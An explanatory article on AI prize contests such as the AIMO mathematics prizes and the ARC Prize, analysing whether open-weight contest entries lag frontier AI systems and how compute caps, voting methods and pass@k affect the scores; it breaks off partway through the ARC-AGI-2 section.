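# Open-weight entries in AI prize contests as a lagging indicator of how frontier capability spreads

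## What are contest-legal open-weight entries, and what are they compared with?

AI prize contests offer money to any team whose system solves enough hard problems under fixed rules. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prizes, funded by the British trading firm XTX Markets, use competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. The ARC Prize, run by an organisation of the same name, uses ARC-AGI, a set of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In most ARC-AGI tasks, a system sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, the newest edition, replaces these puzzles with small games that have no instructions.

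A contest-legal entry is a system that meets a contest's rules. In both contests, it must run offline within limits on hardware and time, and its makers must publish how it works to win prize money. These rules exclude the best-known AI products. Nearly all the strong entries start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. Winning scores usually trail those the large AI laboratories get from their own systems. This gap does not by itself show how long a capability takes to spread from a few laboratories to everybody else, because the rules also lower the entries' scores, by an amount that changes from year to year.

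### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A laboratory that sells a closed model, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers query the model over the internet through an API, an interface that programs use to communicate. A laboratory that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with powerful enough hardware can run or alter the model without asking permission. Some companies do both. OpenAI, for example, also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 116.8 billion parameters. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry for the third AIMO contest built on that model.

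Models described as "open" vary in how much their makers release. Turing Post (2025), an AI newsletter, puts DeepSeek at the more open end because the Chinese company publishes weights, methods and research papers. It puts Meta's Llama 4 in the middle because of its restrictive licence and undisclosed training details. In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a side contest for fully open models, whose makers release the training data and code along with the weights. It admits only the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families. The main AIMO contests require less openness of the model a team starts from.

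Few teams enter a downloaded model unchanged. Most fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, narrower set of examples to adapt its weights to the task. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* (2024) describes a typical case. The team took a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek and trained it first on several hundred thousand problems with prose solutions, then on about 60,000 problems whose solutions mix reasoning with short Python programs. After the prose stage alone, its best result was 8 out of 50 on the public leaderboard. The finished entry, which also had a better method of sampling and voting on answers, won with 29 out of 50 on the private leaderboard.

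### How Kaggle scores a hidden test

Those leaderboards belong to Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data science and machine learning contests. A team uploads a notebook, which is a file of code with the model attached, rather than a set of answers. Kaggle runs the notebook on its own machines against problems the team never sees, and returns only a score.

Kaggle keeps two hidden sets of problems, with 50 in each for AIMO. It scores entries on one set throughout the contest and shows the results on the public leaderboard. After entries close, it uses the other set to produce the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes. The split guards against overfitting, which means tuning a system to the quirks of one test. A team that submits daily and keeps every change that raised its score will keep some that were merely lucky, and testing on new problems exposes them. Organisers also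 limit submissions, to two a day in the first AIMO contest and one a day in the second, according to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025). The ARC Prize calls its live set semi-private and uses its private set once, at the end.

An AIMO 3 answer is an integer between 0 and 99,999, so a blind guess is almost never right, but nobody checks the reasoning behind a correct answer. On ARC-AGI-2, an entry makes two guesses for each test grid, and one of them must match the true grid exactly.

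A score out of 50 is still noisy. Nitarach submitted the same unmodified system 21 times and got scores between 34 and 42, with a mean of 39.3. Part of this variation comes from the time limit. Problems arrive one at a time in random order, so an entry that gets the hard ones early may have little time left for the easy ones. Hugging Face complained of this in 2024. Nakago (2026), an AIMO 3 contestant from the Japanese company Sakana AI, named it in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* as a cause of the large reshuffle in that contest's final standings. The choice of problems adds more variation. If a system would solve 70% of an endless supply of such problems, its score on a fresh set of 50 has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2 problems, so two entries that finish two problems apart may well be equally good.

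### The rules, contest by contest

The AIMO rows in the table come from the sponsor's announcements, XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize* (2024) for the first contest and XTX Markets (2024) for the second, and from accounts by Hugging Face, Moshkov and colleagues, Nitarach and Nakago of the resources they had. The ARC rows come from the organiser's competition pages: ARC Prize (2025) for 2025 and, by comparison, for 2024, then ARC Prize (2026), ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* (2026). A GPU is the type of chip these models run on, and the P100, T4, L4, H100 and RTX Pro 6000 are all NVIDIA GPUs.

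| Contest | Hardware and running time | Internet | Models allowed | Duty to publish | Prize for a threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1 (2024) | One P100 or two T4s; 9 hours for 50 problems | None | Open-weight, released before 23 February 2024 | Code, method, data and model parameters | About $0.79M for 47/50 on both leaderboards |
| AIMO 2 (2024–25) | Four L4s (96 GB in all); 5 hours for 50 problems | None | Open-weight | Code, method, data and model parameters | About $1.59M for 47/50 on both leaderboards |
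| AIMO 3 (2025–26) | One H100 (80 GB); 5 hours for 50 problems | None | Open-weight | Adds a report on training | $1.5M for 47/50 |
| ARC Prize 2024 | Half the compute of 2025 | None | Any that run offline | Code and methods, to win a prize | $600,000 grand prize |
| ARC Prize 2025 | Four L4s, a run worth about $50 | None | Any that run offline under a licence that permits sharing | Code and methods, before the team learns its private score | $700,000 for 85% |
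| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 track | Kaggle's limits for the track | None | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | $150,000 for 85% |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 track | One RTX Pro 6000 | None | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | $700,000 for 100% |

The internet ban is the main thing that keeps closed models out of ARC Prize. A notebook without a connection cannot call GPT or Claude, and no laboratory will give a contestant the weights of its best closed system, so the contest needs no list of forbidden products. Teams can use only what they can download beforehand, attach to the notebook and share under the licence terms.

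Because of the release date in the AIMO 1 row, teams could only use base models that were at least four months old when that contest closed on 27 June 2024. XTX Markets then announced changes to how the second contest would treat open models, and later teams used newer ones. Nitarach, for instance, got a leaderboard score in AIMO 3 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, although the contest had opened in 2025. So when one chart shows contest results from different years, some of the apparent catching-up comes from a change in the rules.

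The compute cap limits which models fit in memory and how long they can work on each problem. In Nitarach's entry, the weights of gpt-oss-120b took up about 75 of the H100's 80 GB, which left about 5 GB of working space for eight parallel attempts at a problem. Nitarach set aside 900 of the 18,000 seconds in the five-hour limit for start-up and mishaps, which left 342 seconds a problem. AIMO 1 allowed nine hours, or up to 648 seconds a problem, but on far slower chips. Both the cap and the exam have changed in each round. AIMO 3 had less total memory than AIMO 2 (80 GB against 96 GB), but all of it was on one much faster chip, and Toulon reports in *Finance's biggest UK taxpayer has a $10m math problem* that the organisers advertised "industry-leading compute resources" along with harder problems.

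ARC Prize states its cap in dollars, and the 2025 rules value the compute for a run at about $50. The organiser's leaderboard page divides this by 120 tasks, which gives 42 cents a task, yet ARC Prize lists the year's winning entries at $0.20 a task. The figures agree if a single run answers both hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2, semi-private and private, which hold 120 tasks each. The $50 then covers 240 tasks at just under 21 cents each. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits the way Kaggle scores a notebook. The difference matters little in practice, because both figures are far below the roughly $2.50 a task that the 2025 rules set as an efficiency condition for the grand prize.

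### What the caps leave free

All these limits apply while the notebook is answering the hidden problems, not during training. The Numina team trained for ten hours on eight H100s, then entered a contest that allowed notebooks at most two T4s. Nakago's team trained its AIMO 3 model on four machines with eight GPUs each, for a contest that allowed one GPU.

Larger models also produced much of the training data. For AIMO 2, Moshkov and colleagues gathered 540,000 problems and used two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to generate 3.2 million solutions. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on some of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, because DeepSeek-R1 itself was too large to run on four L4s. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* calls this knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won ARC Prize 2025, took a similar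 approach. NVIDIA explains that the team could not fit long step-by-step reasoning into Kaggle's running time, so it did that reasoning beforehand in a pipeline that produced synthetic training data.

The Numina team used GPT-4 to write the training solutions that mix prose with Python. The contest rules would not have allowed GPT-4, a closed model, in the notebook, but some of its skill got in through the training data. An entry can therefore carry traces of a frontier system even when every file in it is open. The 20 cents a task covers only running the finished system. Building it costs much more, and no contest caps or measures that cost.

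The contests require winners to publish their work, so they speed up the spread of capability while people use them to measure how fast it spreads. According to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026), a spin-off project that studies the winning systems, a team that wins an AIMO prize must release its code, data and parameters, and since the latest round it must also describe its training. Moshkov and colleagues released their whole dataset and a series of models under a licence that allows commercial use.

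### Three levels of performance

A winning score is hard to interpret without knowing what it is compared with. The most common mistake is to compare the contest winner with the strongest laboratory system and leave out everything in between. It helps to distinguish three levels.

The frontier system is the strongest system that any AI laboratory has at a given date, released or not. Outsiders see only what laboratories choose to show or let others test. For ARC-AGI, they can regularly check an open leaderboard that ARC Prize keeps separately from the contest, without the contest's limits on compute and internet access. The leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, whereas the prize depends on the private ones, so even a same-day comparison uses scores from two different sets of puzzles.

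The uncapped open-weight run uses an open-weight model on the same type of task without the contest's compute cap. It may have better chips, more time, or many more attempts at each problem. For example, the AIMO hosts tested gpt-oss-120b with up to a hundred attempts per problem, while Nitarach's contest entry could make eight within the cap.

Prizes go to contest-legal entries, which can be weaker than the best systems their makers can build. Moshkov and colleagues trained models to compare several candidate solutions and pick the best, and found that this clearly beat a simple majority vote, but the time limit kept the method out of their winning notebook.

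Write *F*, *U* and *C* for the scores of the frontier system, the uncapped open-weight run and the contest-legal entry on one test at one date. The score gap that people usually quote is *F* − *C*, and it splits into two parts:

*F* − *C* = (*F* − *U*) + (*U* − *C*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier system (*F*) solves 48 problems out of 50, the uncapped run (*U*) 45 and the contest-legal entry (*C*) 40. The quoted gap is eight problems. Five of them come from the contest's cap, and only the other three might reflect a real difference between what laboratories have and what the public can download. This split is approximate. *U* − *C* can be negative, since contestants fine-tune for the task and an uncapped run may use the model without fine-tuning. *F* − *U* can include a difference in spending, if the laboratory spent more on each problem than anyone spent running the open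 model.

### Lagging indicators and diffusion

Economists call a measure a lagging indicator when it moves after the thing it tracks. Unemployment is the usual example. Firms delay layoffs when sales first fall and delay hiring when sales recover, so the unemployment rate often keeps rising for months after a recession ends. The rate is accurate about jobs, but someone who used it to judge whether the economy was growing this month would get the wrong answer just after a recession began or ended.

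Contest results have similar built-in delays. A laboratory has to publish a model's weights before contestants can use them, contestants need weeks or months to fine-tune the model, and organisers report final scores only after the contest closes. The 2026 ARC Prize accepts submissions until 2 November and announces results on 4 December. As of early October, the newest evidence from it is an interim award for entries up to the end of June. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winner, a small open model that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing Python.

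These results might track diffusion, the spread of a capability from the few who first have it to many others. Its natural unit is time. If a frontier system first reaches some level of performance in January and a wider group first reaches the same level in October, the diffusion lag at that level is nine months. A score gap is the difference in problems solved at a single date, and converting it to a lag requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The conversion fails once the frontier system solves every problem on the test, because the gap can then no longer grow, even if the laboratories have moved further ahead on harder problems.

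Does the gap between the three levels measure diffusion lag, or does it mostly reflect the limits set by the contest rules? And what can an outsider infer from a winning score, earned offline on one or a few GPUs, about the strongest systems that exist on the same day?

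## What have the AIMO mathematics prizes shown?

The best scores in the three AIMO Progress Prizes were 29 out of 50 in 2024, 34 in 2025 and about 46 in 2026. These scores are not directly comparable because the organisers set harder problems each time. The first contest used problems from intermediate-level high-school competitions, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Moshkov and colleagues describe the second contest's problems as national-level. The third contest's problems ranged from national olympiad level to that of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school students, according to Yoshihara's *SOTAのさらに先へ* (2026), a talk in Japanese by a contestant from Sakana AI.

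One model's scores give a rough idea of how hard the third set was. Yoshihara reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets about 98% on the 2025 AIME, an American contest for strong school students. In Nitarach's AIMO 3 runs, the same model averaged 39.3 out of 50, or 79%, even with eight attempts at each problem and a vote among them. Some of that drop may be unrelated to difficulty. Every AIMO 3 problem was new, whereas AIME problems circulate online and, as Yoshihara cautions, may have entered the model's training data.

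### AIMO 1: 48 attempts and a vote

Team Numina won the first contest, which had 1,161 teams, with NuminaMath 7B TIR. TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model pauses its written argument to run a short program and then continues from the result. The team's notebook used this format many times on each problem.

According to Hugging Face, which worked with the team, the notebook makes 48 copies of the problem and has the model start a solution to each, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. When an attempt finishes a block of Python code, the notebook runs the code and adds to the attempt its output, including the error message if the program crashed. The model then continues writing. This can happen up to four times, which gives the model a chance to repair its own programs. The notebook discards attempts that never produce usable code and submits the most common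 final answer among the rest.

Researchers call this last step majority voting, though the winning answer rarely needs an actual majority. Suppose 11 of 48 attempts give the correct integer and the other 37 scatter over thirty different wrong ones. The correct answer wins easily. Voting fails when the wrong attempts agree with each other, which they may well do, since they all come from one model with one set of habits. Nitarach gives the standard formula for the damage. If *N* attempts have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth only

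*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and Numina's 48 would count as about 3.2. When errors are that correlated, a team that multiplies its attempts by six gains very little.

### AIMO 2: a model trained to use code

NemoSkills, the NVIDIA team that won the second contest, started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The team also wanted the model to mix code into long reasoning, as Numina's had done, but neither DeepSeek-R1 nor QwQ-32B, the strong open-weight reasoning models at the time, produced such solutions when prompted. Moshkov and colleagues suspected that heavy training on reasoning had left both models poor at following instructions about format.

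The team got round this by starting from a weaker model, LIMO-Qwen-32B, which had been trained on only a small number of reasoning examples and still roughly followed prompts. It produced 1.2 million solutions, with some Python for about half the problems. Most of that code was useless because it only checked calculations the model had already done. The team therefore used another language model to classify each block of code by whether it calculated something new and whether it did significant work, and kept about 15,000 solutions. It trained QwQ-32B on those, used it to generate 700,000 more, and kept 260,000. A last round, with an early version of the team's own 14-billion-parameter model, brought the collection to 1.7 million.

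Running code takes time, and the contest allowed five hours, so the team also trained the model to work within a limit on how many programs it could run. The prompt sets the limit, between one and eight, and each result comes back with the number remaining. NVIDIA says its notebook also saved time by storing the model's parameters in a compact eight-bit format, stopping work on a problem once four attempts gave the same answer, and using speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once.

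The team scored 34 out of 50 on the private leaderboard. In the final days it had been unable to improve its public score and was discouraged, according to NVIDIA, and it moved into first place only when entries were scored on unseen problems.

### The March 2025 test against o3-preview

To compare the contest entries with what a laboratory could do at the time, OpenAI and the organisers ran o3-preview, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on the 50 hidden problems behind the AIMO 2 public leaderboard in March 2025. They also reran two leading entries, from NemoSkills and a team called imagination-research, on eight H100 chips instead of four L4s. AIMO Prize published the results on 5 September 2025 under the title *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

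| System | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| NemoSkills, under contest limits | 33 |
| imagination-research, under contest limits | 34 |
| NemoSkills, on eight H100s | 35 |
| imagination-research, on eight H100s | 35 |
| o3-preview, lowest compute setting | 43 |
| o3-preview, higher settings | 46 and 47 |
| Top five teams combined | 38 |
| All teams combined | 47 |
| o3-preview, counting its second-ranked answers | 50 |

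OpenAI's o3-preview scored 43 at its lowest setting, eight more than the open-weight NemoSkills model, which scored 35 when rerun without the contest's cap. AIMO Prize reports this lead as seven, but its own scores make it eight. The contest-legal entry scored 33, so the quoted gap of ten problems consists of eight between the two models and two from the cap. At o3-preview's highest setting the gap is 14, and the cap still accounts for two.

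The rerun was a narrow test of the cap. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, against 96 GB for the contest's four L4s, but the NemoSkills model used the extra hardware only to run faster and longer. The team had picked a 14-billion-parameter model because larger ones would not fit, and with eight H100s from the start it would surely have entered something bigger. The two problems therefore measure only how the cap affected this model, and the effect of having to choose a small model is part of the other eight. A difference of two problems is also well within the noise of a 50-problem test.

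Unlike the others, the last three rows of the table count a problem as solved if any one of several answers is right. By that measure, all the teams in the contest combined matched o3-preview's best single-answer score. Nobody could have entered that combination, because it would have required knowing which team's answer to submit for each problem. o3-preview's score of 50 would likewise have required knowing which of its answers to submit. Nitarach cites this evaluation as commercial models solving 50 out of 50 with enough compute, which is true only if a second guess counts.

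OpenAI's system also had no contest limit on spending. A Kaggle entry cost at most about a dollar per problem to run, since ARC Prize valued a longer run on the same four L4 GPUs at about $50 and an AIMO entry had five hours for 50 problems. o3-preview solved four more problems at its highest setting than at its lowest.

### AIMO 3: an off-the-shelf model

By 1 December 2025, the leader of the third contest already had 38 out of 50, as Deleted User 968128 (2025) pointed out in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a post on a forum for mathematicians who use the Lean proof checker. That was four more than the previous contest's winning score, on harder problems.

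Most of the jump came from a better starting model. Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI had released it, with no further training. For each problem, the notebook sets a time budget by dividing the time left by the number of problems left. It then starts eight attempts with the same prompt and different random seeds. Each attempt can run Python as often as needed in a session that keeps earlier results and includes the usual mathematical libraries. If four of the eight agree on an answer larger than 1, the notebook cancels the others and moves on.

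Otherwise it holds a vote in which each attempt's weight is 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), where entropy measures the model's average uncertainty about its next word. An attempt with entropy 0.4 gets a weight of 3, and one with entropy 0.9 gets a weight of 2, so two confident attempts can match three less confident ones. Nitarach's best submission with this system scored 42, and many variations on the prompts did not reliably beat it.

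Sakana AI's team did try to train gpt-oss-120b further. Yoshihara reports that the team collected 22,287 correct solutions to hard problems, written by stronger open-weight models including Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5, and trained the model on them for ten passes. The team tested it on its own set of 285 recent problems with integer answers. After the second and fifth passes, the model did worse than the original. After the tenth, it did slightly better when eight attempts voted on each answer, getting 78.6% of the problems right, up from 77.9%. The gain is about two problems, which could easily be chance. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 92.3% to 90.9%. Yoshihara concluded that the training had made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve but had not widened the range of problems it could solve.

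Speed mattered more to the team's entry. On a set of 50 problems chosen to mimic the contest, the model needed 342 minutes, over the limit of 300. A newer form of speculative decoding called EAGLE-3 cut this to 253 minutes. The finished entry scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one. The private score includes a half point because, under a new rule, the organisers ran each entry twice and averaged the scores.

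Nitarach, writing in April 2026, gives 46 as the highest score in AIMO 3 but does not say which leaderboard it comes from. Nakago said in July, after the final ranking, that nobody had reached 47. The $1.5 million for that threshold therefore went unclaimed for the third contest in a row.

### Right answers that lose the vote

The organisers also ran gpt-oss-120b on the AIMO 3 problems themselves, many more times than any entry could. They reported pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With 20 attempts per problem, the model correctly answered about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 48. With 100 attempts, it correctly answered about 49. Across the public and private sets, it failed every attempt on only one problem. Nakago's slides give a pass@20 of 47, the prize threshold, which is within the organisers' interval.

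It is tempting to read this as an open-weight model that solves 49 out of 50 olympiad problems and merely lacks the hardware to show it. But pass@k is generous to weak attempts. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Take a problem that it gets right one time in 20:

- With 8 attempts, the chance that a right answer turns up is 34%.
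- With 20 attempts, it is 64%.
- With 100 attempts, it is over 99%.

On average, then, pass@100 counts this problem as solved, although 95 of the 100 answers are wrong. An entry must submit one answer, and a contestant has no answer key to identify the five correct ones.

If a model gives one particular wrong answer a fifth of the time and the right answer less often, voting over more attempts makes that wrong answer more likely to win, and the chance of scoring the problem falls below that of a single attempt. Nakago showed this with a simulation and called pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries, a theoretical upper bound on what a system can score. On Sakana's test set, gpt-oss-120b solved 92.3% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, but only 77.9% by a vote of eight.

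The high pass@k is still evidence of real ability. Answers range over 100,000 integers, so a hundred random guesses would include the right one for about one problem in a thousand. A model that finds the correct answer at least once for 49 of 50 problems must be doing something relevant on nearly all of them.

Nitarach attributes the gap between the best vote (42) and pass@20 (45.5) to "selection loss", meaning that the right answer was among the eight attempts but a more common wrong one outvoted it. The paper twice gives this gap as six points, but the difference between the two figures is 3.5. The gap is about six if measured from the average run of 39.3. Selection loss does not explain all of it, because twenty attempts will sometimes contain a right answer that eight do not. Running more attempts per problem would have broken the time limit.

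Selection loss requires wrong answers to cluster, but Nitarach also reports that they scatter, because the estimated correlation between attempts was negative in all 19 cases. The formula behind that estimate simplifies to −1/(*N* − 1) whatever the attempts produce. It gives −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, exactly the values in the paper. The estimate therefore cannot show whether errors cluster, and the formula for *N*eff may apply fully.

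A better judge would recover the lost answers. Moshkov and colleagues built one for AIMO 2, called GenSelect. It writes a short summary of each candidate solution, then has the model compare up to 16 summaries and reason about which is most promising. To train it, the team sampled groups of 2 to 16 solutions, each group containing at least one right and one wrong. They had QwQ-32B choose from each group and kept the roughly 565,000 cases where it chose correctly. Comparing solutions worked clearly better than marking each one alone. The time limit kept GenSelect out of the winning notebook, although Nitarach credits it with the AIMO 2 victory in a table of past winners.

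A year later the obstacle was much the same. Yoshihara's team estimated that GenSelect could add about eight percentage points on the team's own tests, though results varied a lot from run to run. A rival method, which feeds whole solutions back to the model and asks it for a better one, had an estimated gain of 16.9% but filled the model's limited working memory. The team used neither method. Nakago suggested changing the contest instead, for instance by letting entries submit several answers with a stated confidence in each.

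### Proofs instead of integers

Integer answers also leave a model's reasoning unchecked. Code can find the answer by exhaustive search, and Moshkov and colleagues deliberately favoured training solutions in which a program did a calculation that no person could do by hand. A model can also work out a few small cases and assume that the pattern holds. Nakago described AIMO 3 as "easy to guess, hard to verify". About 260,000 of the 540,000 problems that the NemoSkills team collected for training were proof questions rewritten to have a final answer.

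At the IMO, contestants write proofs, and graders check them for gaps. AIMO uses a different format, and strength in one does not guarantee strength in the other. Nemotron-Cascade-2 is a 30-billion-parameter model whose makers claim gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO. In the organisers' AIMO 3 analysis, it did worse than gpt-oss-120b at every number of attempts from one to a hundred.

By the summer of 2026, perfect scores at the IMO were no longer rare for AI systems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, each announced a score of 42 out of 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that score. Xiaohongshu's result was not yet a success for open models, because the public could not download the system. The company told reporters that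 it had tested an internal version, which it would release soon, according to the Nepali news site Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026).

NVIDIA also entered officially, with a system built on its Nemotron models, and its score is the most reliably graded of any from an open or nearly open system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, traditionally the hardest. The system generates many proofs, scores them with verifiers and continues searching from the best ones. Its purpose-built verifiers overestimated the total, at about 32 points. The search also found a new solution to Problem 6 after 8 hours and 25 minutes, when the contest was over. The published method is useful to other laboratories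 whether or not they can download the finished model.

Results for models that anybody can download come from less formal tests. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 2026 problems with graders who did not know which model had written each proof. Its *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports 30 points for DeepSeek's open-weight model and 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Deedy Das, an American investor, tested four systems on the same problems himself and reported on LinkedIn that each scored 42, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) presents a smaller released model, the 30-billion-parameter SU-01, whose makers claim gold-level results on two slightly older exams, the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

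XTX Markets set up the AIMO fund to encourage the creation of a publicly shared model that could win an IMO gold medal, and on this evidence one either exists or is very close. In a side contest in June 2026, the organisers looked for this ability in fully open models, where it is harder to find. They gave the three fully open model families six IMO-style problems and had experts grade the proofs. Those models start well behind models such as Kimi K3, so their scores will be evidence of what fully open development can do, but not of much about open-weight models in general.

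The IMO also no longer separates the best systems, since several of them solve every problem. Open models look much weaker on First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics. In early October it gave five systems 24 hours to prove ten results without human help, and thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing their source. ProofCouncil, a set of tools that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. A system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors, although the scoring favored submitting nothing over submitting a wrong proof.

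A contest cap does not explain the Kimi K3 system's zero, since the system cost about $2,000 to run, slightly more than ProofCouncil's $1,888 and far more than the $36 for Astra alone. Graders judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This was a single system tested on ten problems, and better tools around the same model might have produced a correct proof or two. But the model, which one tester credited with a perfect IMO paper, solved none of these harder problems, while the closed systems did well on them.

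Frieder, who helps run the AIMO contests, said in a 2025 talk, *AIMO Remarks*, that open models were closing the gap quickly where the field agreed on which tasks to measure. Olympiad problems are the clearest case. Teams can spend years training for them and can download half a million practice problems, while research mathematics has nothing comparable.

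## What has the ARC Prize shown?

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI tasks in 2019. He wanted a test that could not be beaten with the kind of preparation olympiad teams rely on. Every task follows a different rule, so practising on a thousand tasks does not reveal the rule for the next one. An ARC-AGI-1 task typically has three example pairs of grids, with each grid up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The rules use only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, connectedness and small whole numbers. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but leaves out puzzles that brute-force search can solve, and its tasks usually combine two or more rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with no stated goal. The system has to act to learn what its moves do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

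People do well on all of these tests, so impossible questions cannot explain a low score. According to ARC Prize's technical report on the 2025 contest, two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-1: two weeks from the contest result to o3

A program that searched by brute force won the first Kaggle contest on these tasks, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. In the 2024 contest, a team called MindsAI had the best score on the private set, 55.5%, but gave up the prize by choosing not to publish its method. The prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%.

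ARC Prize published those results on 6 December 2024. Two weeks later, it announced that a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 had scored much higher. The model reached 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

The obvious reading is that open entries were 20 or 30 points behind the frontier. But ARC Prize also tested DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model that supplied much of the training data for the second AIMO contest's winner, and in January 2025 it scored only 15.8%, without any contest limits. Taking the lower o3 figure, the gap then splits like this:

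*F* − *C* = 75.7 − 53.5 = 22.2 points

*F* − *U* = 75.7 − 15.8 = 59.9 points

*U* − *C* = 15.8 − 53.5 = −37.7 points

The last term is negative because the contest entry scored far higher than the uncapped open-weight model. Specialised training for one type of puzzle helped far more than using a large general model with no cap. The 22-point gap therefore understates the difference between the general models that laboratories had and those that anyone could download, which was about 60 points.

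General open-weight models took about a year to catch up with the specialised entries of 2024. By December 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 had scored 57% on the semi-private tasks, at about 12 cents per task. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a page of verified results from ARC Prize, lists the July 2026 model at 89.0% for 2 cents per task, just above the 87.5% that o3 had reached nineteen months earlier. By then the frontier was near the top of the test, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% the same month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

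### ARC-AGI-2: a lead that lasted a few weeks

The 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 closed on 3 November with 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. NVARC, the NVIDIA team, won with 24.03% on the private set. The team's announcement calls this a public leaderboard score, but ARC Prize's results list it as private. The next four teams scored 16.53% (the ARChitects), 12.64% (MindsAI), 6.67% and 6.53%.

On the closing day, NVARC was ahead of every laboratory model on the verified leaderboard. The best of these, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, had scored about 18%. NVIDIA could fairly claim that its small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones, but the six-point lead could have been luck. The two systems were tested on different sets of tasks, and on 120 tasks the score of a system that solves about a quarter of such puzzles has a standard deviation of roughly four percentage points.

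Some refinement systems were already ahead of NVARC. A refinement system is a program that has a model propose a solution, checks it against the task's example pairs, which include the correct outputs, then reports what went wrong and asks for a better one. Jeremy Berman, an independent researcher, had used such a loop with xAI's Grok 4 to reach about 29% before the contest closed.

By early December the commercial models had overtaken the winner on their own. ARC Prize (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% for $0.81, and a refinement system by the start-up Poetiq raised that to 54% for $31. Poetiq published its program, but it runs on a closed model, so nobody could enter it in the contest. In February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more expensive mode of Google's model, reached 84.6%, just short of the 85% a contest entry needs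 for the top award.

Frontier models had passed that line by the summer. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4%, which only matched earlier top scores. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cleared 90% on the two older tests, at very low cost.

Contest entries have improved much more slowly. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports the best openly described result from the 2026 contest so far, 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They combined NVARC's published solver with their own AlexNot, which contains no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the example pairs and prefers the one that compresses them best. Alone, it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. On the contest machine it finishes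 all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all the running time for NVARC's solver.

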